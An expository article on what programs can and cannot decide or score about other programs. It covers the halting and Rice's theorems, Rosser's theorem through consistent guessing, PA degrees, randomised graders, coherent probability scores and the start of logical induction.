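# Undecidability limits on programs that grade claims about other programs

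## Programs, claims about them, and what a grader must do

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions a computer program can answer given unlimited time and memory. Several of its best-known theorems concern questions about programs, such as whether a program ever finishes, whether two programs compute the same thing, or whether a program can ever produce a certain output. Software engineers run automatic checkers on such questions every day, and people who hope to verify AI systems would like to check harder ones. The theorems show that no checker can meet every demand one might make of it, but they rule out less than people often suppose. How much less depends on which demand one drops.

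A program here is a finite text in some fixed programming language, which a machine carries out step by step. The usual theoretical model is the Turing machine, a device with a finite table of rules, grouped into "states", and an unlimited tape to write on. A Turing machine can compute whatever a program in an ordinary language can, so the choice of language makes no difference to the theorems. A program halts on an input if it stops after finitely many steps. Otherwise it runs forever, for example by repeating a loop or by searching ever larger numbers for something that does not exist. Because a program is a text, another program can take it as input, as a compiler does.

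A grader is a program that takes a claim about another program and returns a verdict ("true" or "false"), a score between 0 and 1, or an abstention. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) gives as examples the claims that a computation will halt and produce a number larger than 7, that one computation will use less memory than another, and that an operating system's scheduler will not deadlock.

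Ideally, a grader is total, meaning that it returns a verdict or a score on every claim after finitely many steps. A grader that may abstain on some claims, by printing "unknown" or by never answering, is incomplete. A grader should also be sound, meaning that it is never wrong when it gives a verdict. If it gives scores, they should be coherent, which means roughly that they obey the laws of probability and give 1 to whatever a fixed mathematical theory proves. It should cover all programs, including those not written with checking in mind, and finish within the time its user is willing to wait.

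Each demand is easy to meet by itself, but meeting several at once can be difficult. A program that prints "true" for every claim is total and very fast, and a program that always abstains is sound.

### The halting theorem

Suppose someone offers a grader T that takes any program and returns, after finitely many steps, either "halts" or "runs forever", and is always right. A programmer who has T can use it as a subroutine in a new program P:

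```
program P:
    verdict = T(P)
    if verdict is "halts":         loop forever
    if verdict is "runs forever":  stop
```

If T returns "halts", P loops forever. If T returns "runs forever", P stops. T is wrong about P either way, so no such T exists. Logicians call P a diagonal program, meaning one that runs a grader on itself and then does the opposite of the verdict. Strachey (1965) published the argument in almost this form in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Alan Turing had told him a proof in 1953, but he had forgotten the details.

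One step can look suspect, because P passes its own text to T before that text is complete. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the common modern version, which avoids this difficulty. Its program q takes any program p as input and uses the grader to check whether p halts on its own text. If p halts, q loops; otherwise, q halts. The definition of q does not refer to q. The contradiction appears when someone runs q on its own text, because q then halts if and only if it does not halt.

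Textbooks usually credit the theorem to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not appear in it and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. Turing proved some closely related problems undecidable, including whether a program ever prints a given symbol. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar self-referential argument in 1952, and the name "halting problem" comes from Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since the framework was his.

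Given the text of any candidate grader, the proof constructs a program on which that grader fails. Adding P to a list of exceptions does not help, because the amended grader is a new program with a diagonal program of its own. But the proof assumes that T always answers and is always correct, so it breaks down if T may abstain. A sound grader cannot return either "halts" or "runs forever" on P, so it must abstain. If it abstains by never answering, P waits forever for a verdict and therefore runs forever, so the grader has missed a true claim but has asserted nothing false.

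A deterministic machine with finite memory must either stop or return to an earlier configuration and then repeat itself. In principle, then, one can decide whether a program on a real computer halts by watching it for long enough. But a million bits of memory allow 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> configurations, a number of about 300,000 digits, so the theorem, which assumes unlimited memory, is usually the better guide in practice.

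### Why "never" is harder than "eventually"

It is generally easier to confirm that a program halts than that it runs forever. If it halts, running it until it stops confirms this, and the record of the run is a witness, a finite piece of evidence that a simple program can check. If it runs forever, running it for a year shows only that it has not stopped yet.

Some claims of the form "this program never halts" have short proofs, as when the program is a single endless loop, but no method of confirmation works for all of them. *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) describes a program that lists every halting program. In round N, it runs the first N programs for N steps each and prints the numbers of those that have stopped. If a second program could list all the programs that run forever, we could decide whether any given program halts by running both and waiting for it to appear on one of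 the lists. Halting is undecidable, so the second program cannot exist. Any sound grader therefore leaves some non-halting programs unconfirmed.

Proving that a single program never halts can be as hard as proving a famous conjecture. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), a paper on very small Turing machines, illustrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can check these even numbers in order and halt if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program runs forever if and only if the conjecture is true. The same paper mentions a 744-state Turing machine that runs forever if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is true.

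In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. A day later, after several independent checkers had accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The 744-state machine therefore never halts, which could not have been established by running it for any length of time.

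Many claims that matter in practice have the same form as non-halting. One example is "This program never produces a forbidden output." A single bad run refutes this claim, but no finite number of good runs proves it if the possible inputs are unlimited.

### Rice's theorem

Halting is typical of a very large class of questions about programs, and defining that class requires distinguishing textual properties from semantic ones. A textual property concerns how the program is written, such as whether it contains an "if" statement or is shorter than a thousand characters. A grader can check such properties by reading the program. A semantic property concerns what the program does, meaning which outputs it gives on which inputs. If two programs always give the same outputs on the same inputs, and fail to answer on the same inputs, then either both have a given semantic property or neither does.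 One example is "returns the square of its input". "Halts within five steps" is not a semantic property, because a fast program and a slow one may compute the same function, and a grader can check that claim by running the program for five steps.

Rice's theorem is that every nontrivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is trivial if all programs have it or none do, and undecidable if no single program gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case.

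The proof turns a grader for the semantic property into a grader for halting. Take squaring. Suppose a total and sound grader recognises the programs that compute squares, and suppose one wants to know whether some program A halts on some input i. One writes a new program:

```
program t(n):
    run A on i, and discard the result
    return n * n
```

If A halts on i, then t gets past its first line and computes squares. If A runs forever on i, then t never returns anything and so does not compute squares. A verdict on whether t computes squares is therefore also a verdict on whether A halts on i. The grader needs only the text of t, so nobody has to run t, which might take forever. No total and sound grader for halting exists, so none exists for squaring either.

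This argument hardly depends on squares. Let S be any non-trivial semantic property, and suppose that a program that never answers lacks S. (If such a program has S, the same argument works for the negation of S.) Since S is non-trivial, some program B has it. A program that first runs A on i and then behaves like B has S if and only if A halts on i.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated the result for the sets of numbers that programs list, and concluded that no general method extracts any information about the set from the program. He qualified this in the next sentence: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Both the conclusion and the qualification matter, especially because the theorem is a standard starting point for arguments that no program can certify AI systems as harmless.

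Rice showed that the result still holds when the grader considers only programs that answer on every input. It holds even for primitive recursive functions, which are, roughly, those that a program can compute with loops whose length it fixes before entering them. To restore decidability, a restriction has to do more than rule out programs that run forever.

### Families of claims and single claims

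Undecidability, in the sense used so far, is a property of infinite families of questions, so whether one particular program halts cannot be undecidable. For any single question, as Poonen remarks, some program outputs the correct answer, even if nobody knows which program it is. For halting, it is either the program that prints "halts" or the one that prints "runs forever".

The same goes for any finite collection. An appendix to *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper, argues that if a problem has ν instances, there are 2<sup>ν</sup> possible tables of yes-or-no answers. For each table there is a trivial program that prints it, and one of the tables is correct for every instance. So the halting theorem does not by itself rule out correct verdicts on a thousand particular programs.

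This is little help to somebody who does not know which trivial program is correct. For a single claim, the useful question is whether one can prove it. A proof is always a proof in some theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules for which a program can check whether a given text is a valid proof.

The relevant limit here is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives a form that includes an improvement by J. Barkley Rosser: any consistent theory that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic leaves some statement in its own language neither provable nor refutable. (A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.) In the blog post *Rosser’s Theorem via Turing machines*, Scott Aaronson explains how a slightly weaker version follows from the halting theorem. Suppose a theory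 proves only truths, and for every program M it proves either "M halts" or "M runs forever". Then searching through all possible proofs until one settled M would be a total and sound grader for halting. No such grader exists, so for some M the theory proves neither statement. That M runs forever, because if it halted, the record of its run would supply a proof that it did. Rosser's stronger version assumes only consistency, and to prove it Aaronson has to replace halting with a different problem.

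*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes such an M with 7,910 states, a count that others have since reduced. M presumably runs forever, but if the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, are consistent, they cannot prove that it does. This is a serious obstacle because ZFC is more than enough for ordinary mathematics, but it is an obstacle for only one theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any statement one theory fails to prove is provable in another, if only in a theory that takes the statement as an axiom. One then needs a reason to believe the axiom.

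An undecidable family of claims is therefore different from a single unprovable claim, though the two are related. Poonen shows that every undecidable family contains infinitely many claims that any given suitable theory can neither prove nor refute. If there were only finitely many, a program could decide the family by storing the right answers to those claims and searching for proofs or refutations of the rest.

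### Coherent scores

A grader that gives scores looks less exposed, since it can return 0.5 where a verdict would be rash. How much this helps depends on what the scores have to satisfy. Garrabrant and colleagues fix a theory and call an assignment P of numbers between 0 and 1 to its sentences coherent if it meets two requirements:

- if the theory proves φ, then P(φ) = 1;
- if the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

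Suppose a program M is built so that it can only output 1, output 0 or run forever without answering. Let A be the claim "M outputs 1", B the claim "M outputs 0", and C the claim "M never answers". The theory proves that no two of these hold together, so by the second requirement P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C). It also proves that one of them holds, so by the first requirement this sum is 1. Scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 pass this test, while scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 fail because they add up to 1.3. The test requires no other information about M.

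Adding up to 1 is the easy part. Suppose that M outputs 1 after a trillion steps. The record of those steps amounts to a proof of A, so a coherent grader has to give A the score 1 and the other two claims 0. It may not return 0.5 on the ground that nobody has had time to run M. The demand is looser when M never answers:

| What M does | What the theory proves | Coherent scores for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
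| outputs 1 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| outputs 0 | B | 0, 1, 0 |
| never answers | C | 0, 0, 1 |
| never answers | not C | sum to 1, and C may score below 1 |

In the last row, "not C" means only that the theory has no proof of C. A coherent grader can therefore give a true claim a low score, because coherence ties scores to what is provable, and some true claims are not provable.

Even so, no program can compute coherent scores, which Garrabrant and colleagues describe as the state of knowledge that a reasoner might reach after thinking forever. This is because the set of programs that output 1 and the set of programs that output 0 are inseparable, meaning that they are disjoint but no computable set contains all of one and none of the other.

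## A grader that must always answer: the consistent guessing problem

The claim that programs which output 1 are inseparable from programs which output 0 is easiest to understand through a problem about verdicts. In *Rosser’s Theorem via Turing machines*, Aaronson calls it the consistent guessing problem. The grader receives the text of a program M that runs without input. M may accept (output 1), reject (output 0) or run forever, and the grader must meet three conditions:

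- if M accepts, the grader returns "accept";
- if M rejects, the grader returns "reject";
- if M runs forever, the grader returns either verdict, but it does return one.

A grader that meets these conditions, which I will call a consistent guesser, would be total but not necessarily sound. It would not have to determine whether M halts, and its verdict "accept" would guarantee only that M does not reject. The proof of the halting theorem therefore does not apply as it stands. In that proof, the diagonal program can make the grader wrong by running forever, but a consistent guesser may give either verdict on a program that runs forever.

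The obvious methods still fail. The grader can't just run M until it answers, because M may never answer. Running M for a million steps and then returning "reject" always produces a verdict, but the wrong one for any program that accepts later.

### Why no program can do it

Suppose P is a consistent guesser. A programmer can use it to write a program Q, which takes the text of another program M as input:

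```
program Q(M):
    verdict = P("run M on the text of M")
    if verdict is "accept":  reject
    if verdict is "reject":  accept
```

The text in quotation marks is itself a program without input, as P requires. Since P always answers, so does Q.

When Q runs on its own text, it passes P the program "run Q on the text of Q", which describes the run in progress. Q then rejects if P returns "accept" and accepts if P returns "reject". Either way, P has given the wrong verdict on a program that halts, so P is not a consistent guesser.

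Unlike the diagonal program for halting, Q always halts if P is total, so anyone who has a candidate for P can run Q on itself and see the mistake. For example, the method that waits a million steps simulates a million steps of Q's run on itself, finds no answer and returns "reject". Q's run includes this whole simulation, so it takes more than a million steps, and Q then accepts. Raising the limit to a billion steps produces the same mistake on a slower program.

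The argument depends on M having no time limit. If M is guaranteed to answer within N steps, a grader can run it for N steps and report the result.

### Inseparable sets

The programs that a consistent guesser labels "accept" would form a computable set containing every program that accepts and none that rejects. Conversely, any computable set with this property gives a consistent guesser, which returns "accept" for members of the set and "reject" for everything else. Consistent guessing is therefore impossible exactly when no such set exists, which is what it means for the accepting and rejecting programs to be computably inseparable.

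No grader that always answers can separate the programs that accept from the programs that reject, even if it may put programs that never answer on either side. This is stronger than saying that each set is undecidable, because an undecidable set can sometimes be separated from another set. For example, the set of programs that halt is undecidable, but a grader can separate it from the set of programs whose first line is an endless loop by reading the first line of each program.

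Rice's theorem has a stronger version of the same kind. *Recursive Inseparability*, a collection of proofs checked by the Isabelle proof assistant, shows that for any two different sets of numbers that programs can list, the programs that list the first are inseparable from those that list the second. For example, no total grader passes every program that prints nothing and fails every program that prints just 13, even if it may give any verdict on all other programs. It may even give different verdicts to two programs that both print just 14, which a grader for a semantic property may not do.

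The proof uses a program that gets the grader's verdict on the program's own text. It prints 13 if the verdict is "pass" and nothing if the verdict is "fail".

### Rosser's theorem

Deriving incompleteness from the halting theorem required a theory that proves only truths. Rosser's theorem requires only consistency, which is a weaker condition because a consistent theory can prove falsehoods. For example, if a theory F is consistent and strong enough for Gödel's theorems to apply, then adding the false axiom "F is inconsistent" produces another consistent theory. The new theory proves that a search for a contradiction in F will halt, when in fact the search runs forever.

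Consistent guessing tolerates exactly this kind of error. Suppose F is consistent, can reason about programs, and is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every statement in its language. Given a program M, one can go through all possible proofs in F until one of them proves or refutes the statement "M accepts". One then returns "accept" or "reject" accordingly. This search has the three properties of a consistent guesser:

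- It always ends, because F is complete.
- If M accepts, the record of its run supplies a proof that it does. F is consistent, so it contains no refutation, and the search returns "accept". If M rejects, the record supplies a refutation, and the search returns "reject".
- If M runs forever, F may "prove" that M accepts. That is false, but either verdict will do.

No consistent guesser exists, so no such F exists. (Strictly, F must also have axioms that a program can list, since otherwise no program could carry out the search.)

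Rosser's 1936 proof uses a sentence that amounts to "For every proof of this sentence in F, there's a shorter disproof." If F proved the sentence, there would be finitely many shorter texts to check. Either one of them is a disproof, or F can prove that none is, which refutes the sentence. F is inconsistent in both cases. A similar argument applies if F refutes the sentence. Aaronson had worried that comparing proof lengths would have no counterpart in a proof about programs, but the symmetry between accepting and rejecting, which halting and running forever lack, serves as one. A reader then pointed out that Kleene's 1967 textbook presents Rosser's theorem in essentially this way, and Aaronson added the credit to his post.

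### From verdicts to scores

The same limit applies to a grader that returns scores. Suppose it gives every accepting program a score of at least 2/3, every rejecting program a score of at most 1/3, and every other program any score, including 1/2. If its scores are fractions that it prints in full, then returning "accept" for scores above 1/2 and "reject" for all others gives a consistent guesser. Because no program can be a consistent guesser, no program computes such scores.

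The scores might instead be real numbers with infinitely many digits. A program cannot print such a number, but it can approximate it. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) uses the usual definition, in which a program computes a real-valued function if, given any input and any n, it returns a fraction within 2<sup>−n</sup> of the true value. Allowing real-valued scores does not help, because an approximation to within 1/8 is at least 13/24 for an accepting program and at most 11/24 for a rejecting one, so 1/2 still separates them. The same argument applies to bounds of 0.501 and 0.499, with a finer approximation.

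Coherent scores are a special case in which the claim "M accepts" gets a 1 if M accepts and a 0 if M rejects. This is the widest possible gap between the two scores, so no program computes coherent scores.

Mercier and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different route, which shows how much information coherent scores contain. They go through all the sentences of arithmetic in a fixed order and keep either each sentence or its negation, so that the sentences kept so far have a positive probability of all being true. At least one of the two choices always qualifies, and close enough approximations of the scores eventually identify one that does. The result is a complete and consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. If the scores were computable, the theory would be too, which would contradict Rosser's theorem.

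The scores are uncomputable because they must be high for the theorems and low for the sentences that the theory refutes. The paper's conclusion gives a quicker explanation, that a function giving probability 1 to all theorems must have some means of recognising theorems, and no program can do that. Taken literally, this is not quite enough. A function that gives 1 to every sentence gives 1 to all the theorems without recognising any, and even a coherent function may give 1 to sentences that are not theorems.

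Requiring only that a program's estimates rise towards the right score does not help. The scores of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other, and rising estimates for both would let the program compute each score to any precision. There are coherent scores that a program can approach by revising its estimates up and down forever, but the program cannot compute how close its estimates are at any point.

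Mercier and colleagues also consider a stronger condition, named after the logician Haim Gaifman. It requires the score of "some number has property F" to be the limit of the scores of "some number up to n has property F" as n grows. Suppose M never halts. For each n, the theory proves that M does not halt within n steps, so all the scores in the sequence are 0. The condition then gives 0 to "M halts at some step" and 1 to "M never halts", even when the theory cannot prove that M never halts. Scores that meet this condition therefore settle the halting problem. Mercier and colleagues show that such scores must also give 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can even define such a function.

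### Scores that escape

A grader that gives every program a score of 1/2 is computable and useless. A more interesting one gives M a score of

- 1/2 + 2<sup>−t</sup> if M accepts after t steps;
- 1/2 − 2<sup>−t</sup> if M rejects after t steps;
- 1/2 if M runs forever.

Every accepting program scores above 1/2 and every rejecting program scores below it. Even so, a program can compute M's score to within 2<sup>−n</sup>, for any n, by running M for n steps. If M answers in that time, t is known and the program returns the exact score. Otherwise, it returns 1/2, which is off by less than 2<sup>−n</sup> whatever M does later.

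| Scoring | M accepts after t steps | M rejects after t steps | M runs forever | Computable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes |
| shrinking gap | 1/2 + 2<sup>−t</sup> | 1/2 − 2<sup>−t</sup> | 1/2 | yes, to any precision |
| fixed gap | at least 2/3 | at most 1/3 | anything | no |
| coherent | 1 | 0 | depends on the theory | no |

But nobody can get the verdict from the score faster than by running M. If M accepts after a thousand steps, its score first differs from 1/2 in the 302nd decimal place, and computing that many places takes about a thousand steps of M. If the digits computed so far match 1/2, M may halt later or run forever.

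A gap that varies from program to program is also impossible if its size can be computed from M's text, since one would then know what precision to ask for. In the shrinking-gap scoring, the gap depends on M's running time, which no program can bound from the text alone.

### How hard consistent guessing is

Both halting and consistent guessing are beyond any program, but one can still ask which is harder. Computability theorists compare such tasks by means of oracles. An oracle is an imagined source of answers that a program may consult as often as it likes, and task A is at most as hard as task B if a program with an oracle for B can carry out A. (The questions here are about ordinary programs. Programs that themselves consult the oracle raise further difficulties.)

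With a halting oracle, consistent guessing is easy. A program can use the oracle to check whether M halts, then run M and report its answer if it does, or return "reject" if it doesn't. In the comments under *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, Aaronson asked about the reverse, whether a consistent guesser is enough to solve the halting problem. There are many consistent guessers, and they differ in their verdicts on programs that run forever. Infinitely many programs obviously loop, and a guesser's verdicts on those could encode the solution to the halting problem, or anything else. To show that halting is no harder than consistent guessing, one would therefore need a method that works with every consistent guesser.

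No such method exists. The proof first asks which programs halt no matter which consistent guesser they consult. An ordinary program can list these. Whenever the program under test consults the guesser, the lister follows both possible replies. Meanwhile it runs the programs that the questions were about, and it abandons any line of replies that turns out to contain a mistake. If the program under test halts with every consistent guesser, then after a finite time each line has either halted or been abandoned. (If some line went on forever, its replies would belong to a consistent guesser with which the program does not halt.)

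No method turns every consistent guesser into a halting oracle. If one did, we could rewrite any program N that consults a halting oracle so that it consults a guesser instead. The rewritten program would halt with every consistent guesser if and only if N halts. A program with a halting oracle could then decide whether N halts by using the oracle to check whether the lister ever lists the rewritten program. But no program with a halting oracle can decide which programs with a halting oracle halt, because the halting theorem's diagonal program can consult the oracle too.

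Andrew Drucker, replying to Aaronson's question, posted a proof, withdrew it after noticing a case he had missed, and then proved a stronger result. He showed that for any uncomputable set, some consistent guesser does not help a program compute it.

Drucker's proof treats consistent guessers as paths through an infinite tree. Each level branches in two, for the two possible verdicts on the next program in a list. A branch ends when running the programs reveals a wrong verdict on it, so the infinite paths are the consistent guessers. By the low basis theorem, if a program can compute an infinite tree of this kind, the tree has at least one infinite path that is "low", meaning that a halting oracle is enough to decide which programs halt when they consult that path. A low guesser cannot solve the halting problem. If it could, a halting oracle would be enough to decide which programs with a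 halting oracle halt, which is impossible. The low basis theorem does not by itself give Drucker's stronger result. Another commenter pointed out that a 1972 paper by Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare contains both that result and the theorem.

### PA degrees

The oracles strong enough for consistent guessing are those with a PA degree. A Turing degree is a class of tasks that are all equally hard in the sense above. A PA degree is one whose oracles let a program compute a complete and consistent theory that extends Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, note that this is equivalent to being able to extend a universal program with outputs 0 and 1 to a function defined on every input, which is consistent guessing.

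One half of the equivalence is the argument for Rosser's theorem, which turns a complete theory into a guesser. The other half builds a complete theory from a guesser. We start with PA and go through all sentences in order, adding either φ or its negation at each step. To choose between them, we write a program that searches for contradictions with the theory so far. It rejects if it first finds that φ contradicts the theory, and accepts if it first finds that "not φ" does. We then ask the guesser about this program, adding φ if it returns "accept" and "not φ" if it returns "reject".

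If the theory was consistent before this step, at most one of the two choices can lead to a contradiction. If one does, the search halts and the guesser has to give the right verdict, which selects the other choice. If neither does, the search runs forever and either verdict keeps the theory consistent. The theory therefore stays consistent at every step.

A guesser could use the same construction to complete theories other than PA, such as the set theory ZFC if ZFC is consistent. The completed theory might include false statements. For example, it would settle whether the 7,910-state machine of Yedidia and Aaronson halts, but its answer might be wrong.

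### Whether dice help

A program may also toss coins, but this makes no difference for a task with only one solution. As Bienvenu and Porter recount, De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro showed in the 1950s that if a randomised program produces a particular infinite sequence with positive probability, then some ordinary program produces it too. But consistent guessing has many solutions, and coins can help a great deal with tasks of that kind.

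Levin's *Forbidden Information* gives several examples. One task is to produce arbitrarily long strings of bits that have no description half as long as themselves. An ordinary program cannot do this, because the program together with the desired length would be a short description of its output. Coin tosses do it easily. Fewer than 2<sup>50</sup> descriptions have under 50 bits, so the probability that a random 100-bit string has such a description is below 2<sup>−50</sup>, or less than one in a quadrillion. Some sets of coloured square tiles can cover the plane, with matching edges, only in patterns that no program can compute, but for some of these sets dice can generate a pattern. Levin also mentions an artificial theory that, like PA, has no computable completion, but that random choices from a list of pairs of axioms can complete with 99% probability.

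Randomness does not solve the consistent guessing problem. Jockusch and Soare proved in 1972 that a randomised program produces a completion of PA with probability 0. Bienvenu and Porter give a short proof of a sharper result by extending the diagonal argument to randomised programs. A slightly simplified version of the proof starts with a small probability 2<sup>−k</sup> and 2<sup>k+1</sup> programs whose behaviour we can choose. These programs simulate the randomised grader on more and more sequences of coin tosses. Each time they find that sequences with a total probability of at least 2<sup>−k</sup> lead to verdicts that are all still correct, one program that has not yet answered computes which verdict on itself is more probable among those sequences and gives the opposite answer.

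Each such step spoils sequences with a total probability of at least 2<sup>−(k+1)</sup>, so there can be at most 2<sup>k+1</sup> steps and the programs do not run out. When the process stops, the probability that the grader is right about all the programs is below 2<sup>−k</sup>.

A randomised grader's best chance of grading every n-bit program correctly shrinks exponentially with n. The grader could guess how many of these programs eventually answer, run them all side by side until that many have done so, and return "reject" for the rest. If the guess is right, so are all the verdicts. There are 2<sup>n</sup> + 1 possible counts, so the chance of success is about 2<sup>−n</sup>. Levin proves that no randomised program can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For 20-bit programs, 2<sup>−n</sup> is about one in a million, and each further bit halves it.

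Frank Stephan proved a related result about individual Martin-Löf random sequences, which are infinite sequences of bits that pass every statistical test of a certain computable kind. Almost all infinite sequences of coin tosses are random in this sense. Stephan showed that if such a sequence can compute a completion of PA, it can also solve the halting problem. Some random sequences can do both, such as the binary digits of Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses halts. But the probability of producing such a sequence by tossing coins is 0. So although consistent guessing is easier than halting in general, any random sequence that can solve one as an oracle can also solve the other.

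### Levin's theorem and Levin's postulate

The theorem from which Levin derives the bound on randomised programs is about information, and it applies to verdicts from any source. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x. The mutual information of two strings a and b is

I(a : b) = K(a) + K(b) − K(a, b),

the number of bits one saves by describing them together instead of separately. Two copies of a random thousand-bit file have about a thousand bits of mutual information, and two unrelated random files have almost none. Levin had proved in earlier work that neither a computation nor a random process, nor any combination of them, can do much to increase the information that a string contains about a fixed target.

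*Forbidden Information* shows that any consistent guesser's verdicts on all n-bit programs have nearly n bits of mutual information with the first slightly more than n bits of a sequence like Ω. Coin tosses contain k bits of information about that sequence with a probability of only about 2<sup>−k</sup>, so they produce a full set of correct verdicts with a probability of only about 2<sup>−n</sup>.

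This seems to conflict with Drucker's result, because some consistent guessers are of no use in computing Ω. Levin's explanation is that extracting the information requires knowing both the verdicts and their K, the length of their shortest description, and no program can compute K in general.

Levin then moves from mathematics to a claim about the physical world, which he calls the Independence Postulate. Suppose n bits are enough to define a sequence X mathematically, and k bits are enough to say where to find a sequence Y in the world, as a web address does. According to the postulate, the mutual information of X and Y is less than n + k plus a small constant. Ω has a short definition, and a complete consistent guesser would have infinite mutual information with it. If the postulate is true, no such guesser physically exists, whether as a computer, a brain or a community of mathematicians.

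Gödel hoped that mathematicians might keep recognising new axioms as evident, in a way no machine could imitate, and so might answer every clearly stated yes-or-no question. The incompleteness theorems do not exclude this, because they apply only to axioms that a program can list. Levin argues against it inductively. Science explains complicated processes in terms of deterministic and random ones, and neither kind creates information about a mathematical target. Levin concedes that other elementary processes could, and calls the claim "an unprovable postulate, supported by proven arguments", comparing it to the impossibility of getting power from uniform heat. Bienvenu and Porter, who extend the theorem to other tasks, take no position on the postulate and note that Levin does not fully specify what it means to locate a sequence in the physical world.

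Even if one accepts the postulate, it barely restricts verdicts on small collections of programs. Correct verdicts on all n-bit programs contain about n bits of information about Ω, and the postulate allows that much in any record whose address is about n bits long. It would rule out a complete table of correct verdicts for million-bit programs at an address of a few hundred bits, but not one for 20-bit programs.

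## A grader that revises its probabilities: logical induction

No program can compute coherent scores, but a program can approach them. At each numbered stage of its computation, called a "day," it outputs a score for every claim, which it may revise on later days. The program is coherent in the limit if every claim's score converges and the limits are coherent. Such a grader is total on every day, but it is not exact from the start.

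A simple program can score every theorem correctly in the limit. It starts every claim at 0, searches through all proofs, and raises a claim's score to 1 when it finds a proof. But if the theory proves neither φ nor its negation, both stay at 0, although coherent scores would add up to 1. The score of a claim about a long computation is also useless until the program finds a proof, which may take as long as running the computation.

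### Demski's approximation

Abram Demski removed the first fault in 2012 with a random process that builds a theory. *An Untrollable Mathematician*, a later post, describes the basic design. The process draws sentences at random from a distribution that gives every sentence a nonzero probability, and it keeps each sentence that is consistent with those already kept. Demski's version starts from a theory such as PA. If it runs forever, the process produces a complete and consistent theory with probability 1, and the score of φ is the probability that this theory contains φ. These scores are coherent because every such theory contains exactly one of φ and "not φ".

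No program can carry out this process exactly, since no program can tell in general whether a set of sentences is consistent. But a program can approximate it by searching at stage n only for contradictions with proofs up to a certain length. At a later stage it may find a contradiction it had missed and throw out a sentence. This may let in other sentences that the discarded one had excluded, so scores can fall as well as rise.

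The second fault remains because, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out in *Inductive Coherence*, Demski's condition at stage n only requires a score of 1 for claims with proofs of length n or less. Suppose a program prints 7 after a trillion steps. The grader may give "this program prints 7" any score, whether 0.99 or 0.01, until it reaches proofs long enough to contain the record of that run, and by then one could have run the program.

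### Inductive coherence

*Inductive Coherence* tries to repair this by placing conditions on sequences of claims. A sequence φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, … is quickly computable if a program can write out its nth member in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Only the writing has to be fast, so the sequence of claims "program p prints 7 on input n" qualifies however long p runs.

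Let M<sub>n</sub>(φ) be the score of φ at stage n. A grader is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

1. The score of a fixed contradiction tends to 0.
2. If a sequence φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, … is quickly computable and the theory proves that each member implies the next, then M<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) converges.
3. If three sequences are quickly computable and the theory proves, for each n, that exactly one of φ<sub>n</sub>, ψ<sub>n</sub> and χ<sub>n</sub> is true, then M<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) + M<sub>n</sub>(ψ<sub>n</sub>) + M<sub>n</sub>(χ<sub>n</sub>) tends to 1.

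The conditions concern the score of the nth claim at stage n, when the grader may still be far from finding a proof. Suppose every φ<sub>n</sub> is a theorem, and ψ<sub>n</sub> and χ<sub>n</sub> are both contradictions. Exactly one of the three claims is then true, so the sum of their scores tends to 1. The contradictions' scores tend to 0, so M<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) tends to 1. A single claim repeated forever also counts as a quickly computable sequence, so every inductively coherent grader is coherent in the limit.

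Garrabrant and colleagues modify Demski's process to meet these conditions. Their version randomly draws programs that print lists of sentences. A short program that prints a whole sequence of theorems has a good chance of being drawn early, and it then adds all of them at once.

Inductive coherence does not guarantee sensible scores for statistical patterns. If a grader cannot compute the 10<sup>100</sup>th decimal digit of π, a reasonable score for "this digit is a 7" is 0.1. The conditions for inductive coherence push the scores of the ten possible digits towards a sum of 1, but Garrabrant and colleagues see no reason why each score should be near 0.1.

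### Prices, traders and exploitation

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) derives all these properties, and sensible scores for digits of π, from one condition. It treats scores as prices in a market. If φ has a score of 0.6 on day n, anyone can buy or sell a share in φ for 60 cents that day. A share pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false.

Proofs enter the market through a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite set D<sub>n</sub> of sentences on day n and never withdraws any. For example, D<sub>n</sub> might contain all theorems of PA with proofs of at most n characters.

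A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy is a formula that takes the prices through that day and gives the number of shares to buy or sell in each of finitely many sentences. The formula must be continuous, so the order cannot jump when a price changes slightly. One simple strategy makes money whether or not φ is true by buying shares in whichever of φ and "not not φ" is cheaper and selling the same number in the other.

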